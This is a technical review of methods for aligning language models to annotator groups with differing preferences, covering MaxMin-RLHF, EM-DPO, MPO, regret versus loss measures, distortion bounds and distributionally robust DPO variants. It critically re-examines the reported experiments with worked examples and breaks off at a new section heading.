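The small experiment uses GPT-2 and film reviews from the IMDb dataset. Simulated annotators in the majority (80% of the data) prefer positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier, and those in the minority (20%) prefer shorter responses. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. Chakraborty and colleagues report these results, including the averages, only in charts. The two preferences are compatible, because a review can be positive and short, and each group was indifferent to what the other wanted. The experiment shows that a single reward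 model can fail to capture a compatible minority preference, but it does not test preferences that conflict.

The larger experiment uses Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 in the role of the annotators. It covers three pairs of opposed groups:

- answers that a primary school pupil could follow, against answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow
- concise answers, against very informative ones
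- friendly and funny answers, against unfriendly ones.

Each group has 40 simulated annotators, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the clustering on the 60 training annotators from two groups, with the number of clusters set to two. By the fourth round, the procedure had sorted every annotator correctly.

They also trained a single reward model on the first pair of groups, mixed in different proportions. Its accuracy on the second group fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 48.8% at 2:1 and 42.0% at 10:1, while its accuracy on the first group rose from 66.8% to between 71.6% and 72.8%. The "total" accuracy they report falls from 68.6% to 56.8%, but it is the unweighted average of the two groups. Weighted by the groups' shares in the training data, accuracy at 10:1 is about 69%, so overall accuracy on a test set with the same imbalance would not reveal the second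 group's loss.

GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers to 50 instructions with those of the untuned Tulu2-7B. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over the three pairs of groups. Group A is the majority in the unequal mixtures.

| Training | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 56.3 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
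| Single reward, 6:1 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 50.2 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that MaxMin-RLHF keeps a high win rate while single-reward training does poorly for the minority. In their tables, the majority did better under MaxMin-RLHF in six of the nine comparisons with unequal mixtures, and worse by 0.3 to 1.1 points in the other three. However, a win rate measured on 50 instructions has a standard error of about seven points, so a loss of a few points for the majority would not be detectable.

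The minority gains more, 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 mixture, but this comparison overstates the benefit of MaxMin-RLHF. The paper reports one MaxMin-RLHF result for each pair of groups, and the only clustering data it describes are evenly split, so the fair baseline appears to be the 1:1 mixture. Over that baseline, group B gains 4.3 points on average and group A gains 1.4. The experiment does not show whether EM could find a minority of one annotator in eleven.

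MaxMin-RLHF's win rates for the two groups add up to between 110% and 118%. If GPT-4 had treated the two instructions in a pair as exact opposites, each win for one group would have been a loss for the other, and the two rates would have added up to 100%, ignoring ties. GPT-4 was probably also rewarding qualities that both groups value, so part of the gain is a general improvement over the untuned model.

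### An ensemble of DPO policies

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply EM without any reward models. Their method, EM-DPO, keeps one policy for each cluster and computes the probability of a choice from the policy's margin. It also replaces the all-or-nothing assignment with shares. If η_k is the current estimate of cluster k's size, annotator i belongs to cluster k with weight

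γ_ik = η_k · (product of cluster k's probabilities for i's choices) / (the same quantity summed over all clusters).

Each cluster's policy then trains on all the comparisons with the DPO loss, weighted by γ_ik, and the new η_k is the average of γ_ik over annotators. In the example above, with equal starting sizes, Chloe would belong 53% to the first cluster and 47% to the second. The refitted models would give the short answer probabilities of 76% and 28%, respectively, and in the next round her share in the first cluster would fall to 35%. Soft shares keep one borderline annotator from pulling a model towards her choices.

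The result is an ensemble of policies, which is useful if developers know which one suits a user. For users of unknown type, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the ensemble into one policy with a min-max regret rule. Cluster k's regret is the expected reward of its own policy minus that of the combined policy, with both rewards computed from cluster k's policy. Any constant added to a cluster's rewards cancels in the subtraction. The combined policy minimizes the largest regret plus the usual KL penalty.

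Optimizing this rule directly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, so Chidambaram and colleagues use an approximation. They weight the comparisons by cluster, train with DPO for a few batches, then measure the regrets and raise the weights of clusters with high regret. A variant that needs less compute trains no new policy and draws each answer from one of the existing policies, with probabilities that solve a small zero-sum game.

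One test uses simulated users built from the GlobalOpinionQA surveys, with 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training users answers 32 questions. The test draws each user's answers from the country's actual distribution, whereas the GR-IPO study kept only each country's most popular answer. The table shows how accurately each method orders the two options, in percent.

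| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the country known | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

EM-DPO gains 2.9 points for Britain, the smallest group, but loses 1.7 for Indonesia, and the average gain is about half a point. The scoring also favors EM-DPO because, for each country, it uses whichever policy in the ensemble has the highest average margin on that country's test data, while ordinary DPO has only one policy. Average margins rose much more, but, like the lower losses in the GR-IPO study, they are not evidence of a closer match to a country's opinions.

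The largest regret was 1.73 for the combined policy, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for sampling uniformly from the ensemble. In a second test, on personality questions, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the regret as almost halved, which is true compared with uniform sampling in both tests, but compared with ordinary DPO only in the first. They measure regret for the clusters that EM-DPO found, so if those clusters do not match the real groups, a low regret is weak evidence of how well the policy serves any real group.

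### What the choices can reveal

Whether any method can recover the groups depends on what data each annotator provides. The 74% preference for A in the 80/20 example could come from two opposed groups or from a uniform population in which everyone chooses A 74% of the time. With one choice per annotator, the two cases are indistinguishable. With two independent choices on the same pair, an annotator would make the same choice both times 82% of the time in the divided population and 62% of the time in the uniform one.

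Chidambaram and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose half the annotators have some set of preferences and the other half have the reverse. Every pair of responses then splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. If each annotator makes only one choice, the data cannot distinguish the two cases, however many annotators there are. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice between two options can hide the fact that some annotators have no preference. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons do not even determine the average reward across users.

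One remedy is to collect many varied comparisons from each annotator, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. Another is to have annotators choose among three responses. Suppose the responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and reward is 2 × length for half the annotators and −2 × length for the rest. Annotators would choose the middle response only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires a linear reward, unlimited annotators, enough variation in the responses, and preferences that are independent of which responses an annotator sees.

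The personality test shows how much of this holds in practice. Its simulated users choose between phrases that express personality traits, and each user makes only one choice. There are three types of user. Two of them have exactly opposite preferences and make up 30% of users each, and the third makes up 40%. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | Type 1 (30%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
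| DPO with the type known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

With two options, EM-DPO does little better than ordinary DPO for the opposed types, as expected from the proof. With three options, it is five to seven points more accurate than ordinary DPO for those types but about three points less accurate for the largest type. Chidambaram and colleagues call three-option EM-DPO the best method on every measure, but two-option EM-DPO and ordinary DPO are both more accurate for the largest type. For the opposed types, three-option EM-DPO is still 18 to 19 points less accurate than training with known types, so a guarantee for unlimited annotators does not ensure good clusters in a finite dataset.

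The problem is much easier when group membership is recorded. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that needs only one comparison per user, provided that developers name the groups in advance and can see each user's membership both in training and in use. The method guarantees that no fixed distribution of answers would be much preferred to the policy on average within any group. This holds for all the groups at once, even if they overlap. With T users and a group share of p, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√(Tp), so for the same error, a group of 5% needs four times as many users in total as a group of 20%.

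For each group, they divide the average utility of the best fixed distribution of answers by that of the policy, so 1 is a perfect match and higher is worse. On real people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons for training, the worst group's ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignores groups.

### Mixing finished policies

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and a reinforcement learning run. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, criticize it as expensive, and as unstable because it has to balance competing objectives. Their main text reports neither training times nor a measure of instability, so the critique rests on how the method works. Their alternative, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), trains one policy for each group and then combines the finished policies:

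π(y | x) ∝ π_1(y | x)^λ_1 · … · π_K(y | x)^λ_K.

The weights λ are non-negative and add up to one. To find them, the algorithm repeatedly samples a prompt and several responses from the reference policy, estimates how λ affects the formula's normalizing constant, and adjusts the weights. This stage trains only these K weights.

The formula solves the max-min problem after Wang and colleagues shift the rewards. They subtract β · log E[exp(r/β)] from each group's reward for a prompt, where E averages over the reference policy's responses. Adding a constant to a group's reward raises this term by the same amount, so the constant cancels. Wang and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues, in work on reinforcement learning with several parties, instead subtract the lowest reward of any response.

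After this change, each group's best achievable KL-regularized reward is zero, and a policy π falls short of it by β · KL(π ‖ π_k), the alignment gap. MPO therefore minimizes the largest alignment gap, which makes it closer to the min-max regret rule than to MaxMin-RLHF. In the 80/20 example with β = 1 and an even reference policy, both weights are one half, the combined policy gives the two responses equal probability, and both gaps are 0.51.

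Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B, using three objectives (helpful, harmless and humorous) as the groups instead of groups of people. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which merges the single-objective models with equal weights. The table gives each model's win rate against the reference model, in percent, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Method | Lowest of three, β = 0.1 | Average, β = 0.1 | Lowest of three, β = 0.5 | Average, β = 0.5 |
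|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 50.7 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 51.9 |

MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate was no higher than that of an equal-weight merge at either setting. This counts against it, but the comparison is uneven because MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made reward models, while the other methods built on policies tuned with DPO for the study. At β = 0.1, MPO had a small lead on the lowest win rate, but its average was 2.4 points below that of Reward Soups.

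MPO has to keep all K policies in memory, and it assumes that developers already know the groups. Wang and colleagues leave unrecorded preferences to future work. Developers could use the cluster policies from EM-DPO in MPO, but any clustering errors would then carry over to the mixture.

### How many clusters?

The number of clusters matters more under a worst-case rule than under an average, because each cluster counts fully however few annotators it has. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number to the true value and do not test other values. Chidambaram and colleagues tune it. Their regret results for the personality test list four clusters, although the simulation has three types, and they do not report a run with three.

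With too few clusters, different groups share a reward model, which then fits their average preferences. A small group is the most likely to be left without its own cluster, because a separate model would improve the fit for only a few annotators. The max-min rule cannot protect a group without its own cluster.

Using too many clusters treats chance differences between annotators as group differences. In the four-annotator example, suppose a third cluster separates Chloe, who chose the short answer twice, from Dev, who chose it once. The two clusters at 90% and 30% become three at 90%, 40% and 20%. Under MPO's rule, with β = 1 and an even reference policy, the combined policy's probability of a short answer falls from 64% to 58%, only because one annotator now counts as a group. A cluster of careless annotators could gain influence in the same way, and it may be impossible to tell from the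 choices alone whether its members are careless or a real minority.

Developers can choose the number of clusters by holding back some of each annotator's comparisons and picking the number that best predicts them. This requires each annotator to have made enough comparisons to spare some. They cannot rely on the fit to the training comparisons, because adding a cluster never makes the best achievable fit worse. In the example, the log-likelihood (higher is better) rises from −13.5 with one cluster to −9.4 with two, and to −9.1 when Chloe and Dev are put in separate clusters.

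Choosing the right number of clusters does not guarantee finding the right clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a poor solution. They use K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, to set the starting point, and suggest annotators' demographic details as an alternative. They also acknowledge that preferences probably vary continuously, in which case any number of clusters is an approximation and which cluster is worst off depends partly on where the boundaries fall.

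## By what measure is a group worst off?

Even when developers know the groups, they have to decide which one counts as worst off. GR-DPO defines it as the group with the highest loss, MaxMin-RLHF as the one with the lowest reward, and the ensemble method of Chidambaram and colleagues as the one with the highest regret. The worst-off group in the same data can differ depending on the measure, and training on different measures can produce very different policies.

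### Loss against regret

Suppose groups A and B answer different prompts, so their preferences do not conflict. Members of A make the same choice 95% of the time, and members of B 60% of the time. Part of each group's loss comes from this inconsistency, and no policy can remove it. If a group chooses one response with probability p, its lowest achievable loss is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is about 0.20 for A and 0.67 for B.

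Partway through training, the losses are 0.50 for A and 0.68 for B. The policy's implied preference is then 62% for A's usual choice and 54% for B's, which is far from A's preferences and close to B's. A highest-loss rule still picks B, although B's loss can fall by only 0.01. A regret rule picks A, whose loss can fall by 0.30.

Once B's loss reaches 0.67, the highest loss cannot fall any further, so the worst-group objective has the same value whether a policy leaves A's loss at 0.50 or lowers it to 0.20. Brodkey and colleagues make this point about GR-DPO, which controls the largest group loss but not how far each group's loss is from its own minimum. The adaptive weights make the problem worse, because B keeps gaining weight as long as A's loss stays below 0.67.

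*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes using regret, which subtracts each distribution's minimum loss to remove the part due to noise. The minimum is unknown, but developers can estimate it by training a separate policy on each group and measuring its loss on held-out comparisons. For a small group, this policy will probably fit poorly, which makes the estimated minimum too high and the group's regret too low. The method would then overlook the groups it is most important to find. Regret can also be harder to optimize than loss. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that regret objectives become NP-hard under general convex constraints when several labelled datasets are combined to predict on an unlabelled one.

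The choice of measure also matters when the groups must get the same answer. Suppose group A chooses response X over Y 95% of the time, group B chooses Y 60% of the time, and the policy has no information that distinguishes the groups. Minimizing the highest loss gives a fitted preference of 50% for X. Minimizing the highest regret gives 70%, at which both groups have a regret of 0.20. Regret therefore favours the group whose choices are more one-sided. That seems fair if B's members hardly care which response they get, but not if 60% of them strongly want Y and 40% strongly want X. Loss and regret are the same in both cases.

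### Comparing rewards across groups

Reward seems closer to what a worst-off group lacks, but comparisons do not determine the level of reward. The table applies each measure to the policy in the first example, with β = 1 and an evenly split reference policy. A's usual choice has a Bradley-Terry reward 2.94 higher than the alternative, and B's is 0.41 higher.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Worst off |
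|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.68 | B |
| Regret in loss | 0.30 | 0.01 | A |
| Expected reward, with the less popular response at 0 | 1.83 | 0.22 | B |
| Expected reward, with the more popular response at 0 | −1.11 | −0.19 | A |
| Regret in expected reward | 1.11 | 0.19 | A |

The two rows for expected reward differ only in an arbitrary constant, which cancels in the regret. Shirali and colleagues' objection to max-min rules is based on this constant.

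Regret does not solve the problem of scale. If a user chooses between x and y with probability sigmoid(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where u is the user's utility and s is how reliably choices follow it, the data determine only the product of s and the utility difference. Two groups produce the same choice probabilities if one cares three times as much about an answer but chooses a third as reliably. A's lead of 2.94 may mean that A's members have more at stake than B's, or only that they read more carefully or agree more with each other.

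*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that the Bradley-Terry model gives two improvements equal importance whenever annotators choose them equally often. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, for example, while people may disagree about how bluntly an answer should deliver a medical diagnosis, even though the second choice matters more. The paper also reports that Bradley-Terry rewards poorly predicted the numerical ratings annotators gave directly.

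Raising the lowest reward requires the groups' rewards to share a common zero and a common unit. Minimizing the highest regret or maximizing the average reward requires only a common unit. The DPO loss requires neither, since it depends only on the probability of the recorded choices, but it measures how predictable a group's choices are, not how well the model serves the group.

### The worst-off group or the average?

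Egalitarians hold that the people with the least have the strongest claim to any improvement. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know what position in society they would occupy would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible. By the same reasoning, someone who did not know which user they would be would prefer a model that serves every group tolerably to one that is slightly better on average but regularly fails some group. Rawls measured people's positions by goods such as rights, opportunities and income, partly to avoid comparing how satisfied different people are, but preference data measure only satisfaction.

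The economist John Harsanyi started from a similar uncertainty but argued that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average utility. Utilitarians count a gain equally whoever receives it, and they object that a max-min rule accepts any loss to others for a tiny gain to the worst off. In the first example, a highest-loss rule would let A's loss rise from 0.20 to 0.67 in order to reduce B's from 0.68 to 0.67.

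Average preference training is not a utilitarian rule either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes pooled Bradley-Terry fitting as a hidden social welfare function. According to the survey, the result depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss, and the method can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call high average utility a minimal requirement for serving diverse users and ask whether current methods meet it.

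Their impossibility proof uses a population in which these rules give very different results. Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses by the formula above, with the same *s* for everyone. (The paper writes β for *s*, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A fifth of users assign a utility of 1 to response *a* and 0 to every other response, while the rest assign 0 to *a* and 0.1 to every other response. When *s* is 5, the first group almost always chooses *a* and the second chooses it 38% of the time, so across all users *a* is chosen in about half of its comparisons.

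The table shows what a single policy would do when there are two responses, a and b, and the reference policy gives each equal probability. The three utility-based rules assume that developers know the utilities, and they ignore the KL penalty.

| Rule | Answers a | Utility of the 20% | Utility of the 80% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
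| Smallest maximum regret in utility | 91% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Average DPO loss, or highest DPO loss | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Highest minimum utility | 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The utilitarian rule gives the minority everything because its preference is much stronger. The egalitarian rule gives both groups the same low utility, since the majority cannot get more than 0.1 from any answer. An egalitarian can reply that the rule should prevent a utility of zero for 80% of users. The comparisons do not determine whether the minority's 1 is really ten times the majority's 0.1.

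### How much utility can comparisons secure?

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. They take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons, so 1 is perfect. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses and assumes utilities between 0 and 1. The main quantity is

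D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5, and is close to s/2 for large s.

Under their lower bound, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(s) when each user makes one comparison and there are many responses. The proof uses the population above. Every pair of responses splits 50/50, so a method can only guess which response is the special one. When users make two or more comparisons each, the bound still applies to any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability if that response loses to every other one.

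Nash learning from human feedback matches this bound. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons, and its distortion is at most D(s) for any population, reference policy, KL limit and mix of compared pairs. The proof has three steps:

1. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility.
2. The probability that a user prefers x to y is at most 1/2 + s · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y)), where ℓ = (sigmoid(s) − 1/2)/s.
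3. This bound is linear in the utilities, so it still holds after averaging over users. The Nash policy's average utility must therefore be at least 4ℓ times the highest, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(s).

RLHF does less well. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues bound its distortion by D(s)², which is 6.4 at s = 5. With a KL limit, they construct cases in which distortion grows exponentially with s. In these cases, one response, c, appears in almost all the comparisons, but the reference policy hardly ever produces it. The KL limit keeps c rare, so the policy has to choose between two other responses, a and b. The fitted rewards mostly reflect how a and b fare against c, and they can rank b above a because a tiny minority loves b, even though a has a far higher average utility. The result also applies to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this setting.

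The construction relies on a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without this mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer this for RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before tuning the policy. They show that in a representative range of KL penalties, distortion is of order s · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two response distributions. If the distributions match, distortion is of order s, the best possible up to a constant. Brodkey and colleagues state the theorem for s of at least 1, with both responses in each comparison drawn independently from the reference policy and unlimited comparisons for fitting the rewards.

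This weakens the claim that RLHF fails whenever users disagree. But B may be large for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses. The bound also applies only to the average. In the population above, a policy that always answers *a* has a perfect distortion of 1, although 80% of users get nothing.

### A welfare guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues extend the Nash guarantee to each group separately. Let W_k be group k's average utility under the learned policy and W_k* the highest average utility that any single distribution of answers within the KL limit could give the group. Their result is

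W_k ≥ W_k* / D(s) − 2ε_k / s,

for all groups at once, with a probability that developers choose in advance. Here ε_k limits the margin (wins minus losses, as a share of comparisons) by which any fixed distribution of answers beats the policy within group k. Besides known groups, the theorem assumes a single prompt, one comparison from each independently drawn user, and Bradley-Terry choices with the same s for everyone. The benchmark is the group's own best, so this is regret expressed as a ratio. A difference and a ratio can still disagree. A group at 0.1 out of a possible 0.2 has the worse ratio, but a group at 0.6 out of 0.9 has the larger shortfall.

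The error term ε_k is large at realistic sample sizes. With four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5, 95% confidence and 3,000 users, the formula gives an ε_k of about 0.85 for the whole population and over 2 for a group making up 20% of it. Since a margin cannot exceed 1, the bound for the smaller group is uninformative. Lowering its ε_k to 0.1 would take nearly a million comparisons on one prompt, even with the more efficient of the two ways of choosing pairs.

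Two further theorems show how the guarantee depends on the groups. If group labels are unrelated to preferences, no method can guarantee any group more than 1/D(s) of its benchmark, but if members of a group largely agree, the guarantee is much stronger. Suppose s is 5, the group's benchmark is 0.8, and members would gain only 0.05 on average if each received a personal favourite. With unlimited data, the policy gives the group at least 0.72, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.32.

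In the coffee experiment, two population-wide methods, which learned one distribution for everybody, both raised average utility above that of serving the coffees at random but lowered it for several groups. The better of the two had a worst-group ratio of 1.25, compared with 1.12 for random serving. The simulated choices in this test always followed the ratings, which makes s infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. With s = 4, the group-conditioned method had a ratio of 1.09 and the better of the two population-wide methods had 1.23.

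### Rescaling rewards within preference groups

Another way to make rewards comparable is to put every group's rewards on a common scale before training. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reinforcement learning method called P-GRPO. It modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where a "group" is several sampled answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of these answers from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely.

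P-GRPO instead uses the mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all rewards seen so far for preference group p:

advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p.

The method requires a group label for every training example. It does not take a maximum over groups, so it is not a worst-group objective. Dividing by σ_p makes a typical difference in reward count equally in every group, which is an assumption about how reward scales compare across groups.

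Wang, Peters and colleagues argue that GRPO favours dominant preferences because it treats rewards from different groups as interchangeable. But in their algorithm, all the answers in a batch are for the same prompt and user preference, so subtracting the batch mean already removes differences in average reward between groups. In their worked example, three groups have answers that pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, and GRPO's average update strengths are 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. They say that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance, but their formulas for μ_p and σ_p give the same three numbers. The methods do differ when the spread of rewards varies between prompts. If all answers to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, GRPO magnifies the small differences and P-GRPO does not.

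The main test uses MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Given a short list of films, the model predicts which one a user watched next. The groups are ten clusters of users based on age, gender and occupation. The table shows accuracy in percent and the gap between the best and worst clusters in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
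|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| GRPO normalized by cluster within each batch | 73.7 | 11.2 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3 | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7 | 11.3 |

Only P-GRPO's gain over GRPO was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The paper calls P-GRPO the most equitable method, but normalizing within each batch gave a slightly smaller gap. The paper does not report the worst cluster's accuracy in this comparison, and a gap can narrow because the best cluster does worse. The text gives accuracies of 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO on questions with four options, but does not explain why they differ from those in the table.

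The gain disappeared when clusters were assigned at random, which suggests that it depends on meaningful groups. On three text-generation tasks with the same model, P-GRPO raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, by 0.006 to 0.031. A language model judge preferred P-GRPO's answers to GRPO's in every cluster on the two tasks for which the paper reports this test. These experiments rewarded correct film choices and similarity to reference texts, so they do not test how P-GRPO handles rewards learned from human comparisons.

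## How are comparisons reweighted when there are no groups?

Every measure of the worst-off group needs a list of groups, but many preference datasets record only a prompt, two responses, and which one was chosen, not who chose it. Distributionally robust optimization still works on such data if the adversary acts on individual comparisons. The distance measure that defines the uncertainty set determines what the adversary does to them.

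To show the difference, suppose a batch of four comparisons has DPO losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0, which average 0.775. The policy ranks the first two as the annotators did, with margins of about 2.3 and 1.1. Its margin on the third is close to zero, and it ranks the fourth the wrong way round, with a margin of about −1.9.

### Total variation: from the easiest to the hardest

The total variation distance between two sets of weights is the share of weight that has to move to turn one into the other, so an adversary with radius ρ can move up to a share ρ of the weight. Moving an amount w from a comparison with loss a to one with loss b raises the weighted loss by w · (b − a). The adversary therefore does best by moving weight from the lowest-loss comparison that has any left to the highest-loss comparison.

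Each comparison in the batch starts with a weight of 0.25. With a radius of 0.25, the adversary moves all the weight of the first comparison to the fourth. The weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the loss rises to 1.25. With a radius of 0.5, the second comparison's weight also moves to the fourth, and the loss is 1.675. With a radius of 0.75, the fourth comparison has all the weight and the loss is 2.0.

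In a larger batch, the easiest share ρ of the comparisons gets zero weight, and the hardest comparison gets all the weight they lose. With 128 comparisons and a radius of ρ = 0.1, the hardest one counts about 14 times as much as in a plain average. If its label is wrong, the policy trains most on an error, which is why optimistic reweighting gives the hardest comparisons less weight.

### KL divergence: exponential weights

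The KL adversary spreads the extra weight more smoothly. Let p_i be the original weight of comparison i (here 0.25), q_i its new weight and l_i its loss. The adversary solves

maximize Σ q_i l_i, subject to Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i) ≤ ρ and Σ q_i = 1.

Attach a multiplier τ to the first constraint and μ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to q_i to zero:

l_i − τ · (log(q_i / p_i) + 1) − μ = 0.

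Solving for the new weight gives q_i = p_i · exp(l_i / τ) · exp(−(μ + τ) / τ). The last factor is the same for every comparison, so it only ensures that the weights add up to one:

q_i = p_i exp(l_i / τ) / Σ_j p_j exp(l_j / τ).

The multiplier τ acts as a temperature. If one comparison's loss exceeds another's by τ, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A very high temperature reproduces the average, and a temperature near zero puts all the weight on the comparison with the highest loss.

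At a temperature of 1, the exponentials for the batch are 1.11, 1.35, 2.01 and 7.39. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.09, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.62, and a loss of 1.41. All four comparisons keep some weight, whereas the first had none under total variation.

The radius determines the temperature, because the weights must lie exactly at distance ρ from the original ones. In the batch, a temperature of 1 corresponds to a radius of 0.32. Developers usually fix the temperature instead, which makes the radius depend on the losses. If every loss in the batch halved, the same temperature would correspond to a radius of 0.08. So the set of distributions that a fixed temperature protects against changes during training.

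### Wasserstein distance: a gradient penalty

A Wasserstein adversary changes the comparisons themselves instead of their weights. If it moves comparison i by a small distance d_i, the loss rises by at most about g_i · d_i, where g_i is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to that comparison.

With the second-order Wasserstein distance, the budget limits the average of d_i² to ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the adversary does best by making each d_i proportional to g_i, and the worst-case loss is approximately

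average loss + ρ · sqrt(average of g_i²).

The second term is a gradient penalty. Training on it makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in its input, without a search for the worst distribution.

Suppose that moving any of the four comparisons by one unit can lower its margin by one unit. Each g_i is the slope of the DPO loss, which is 0.10, 0.26, 0.50 and 0.86 for the four comparisons. With a radius of 0.25, the penalty is 0.13 and the total is 0.90. The adversary moves the hardest comparison furthest, but all four keep the same weight.

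| Adversary | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 2.0 | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average) | weight 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| Total variation, radius 0.25 | weight 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| KL, temperature 1 | weight 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.25 | moved by 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The resulting losses can't be used to rank the adversaries by severity, because the adversaries' budgets are in different units. In the table, for example, the KL adversary moves 37% of the weight and the total variation adversary moves 25%.

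Reweighting can prepare a policy only for preferences that are already in the data. For example, a KL adversary can raise the weight of the tenth of comparisons that come from people who prefer a different kind of answer, but it can't teach the policy about those people's preferences if the data contain none of their comparisons. A Wasserstein adversary can also put weight on comparisons outside the data, and which ones it can reach depends on the distance measure used for texts.

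### KLDPO and WDPO

Xu and colleagues turned the last two adversaries into training methods. In Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO), each step gives every comparison in a batch a weight proportional to exp((l_i − average loss) / τ), where l_i is the comparison's DPO loss, and updates the policy on the weighted loss. Subtracting the average doesn't change the weights after they are normalized to sum to one. In Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), each step adds the gradient penalty to the average DPO loss.

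WDPO relies on several approximations. Gao and colleagues proved the formula with the penalty for a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the words. Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient at the output of the model's embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The nearby comparisons are therefore points between words and do not correspond to any text a person could write.

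They also replace the square root of the average of g_i² with the average itself, because each GPU handles only a few comparisons at a time and so its estimate of the average is noisy. They call this an upper bound, since √x is less than x when x exceeds 1. But g_i contains the factor β, which was 0.01 in their Llama experiments, so the average of g_i² may well be below 1. If it is, the replacement makes the penalty smaller.

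The penalty also does not account for changes in labels, even though the preference shift that motivates Xu and colleagues is such a change. It uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings, which measures only sensitivity to wording. The Wasserstein set could in principle include flipped labels, but their implementation of WDPO leaves them out.

### How low can the temperature go?

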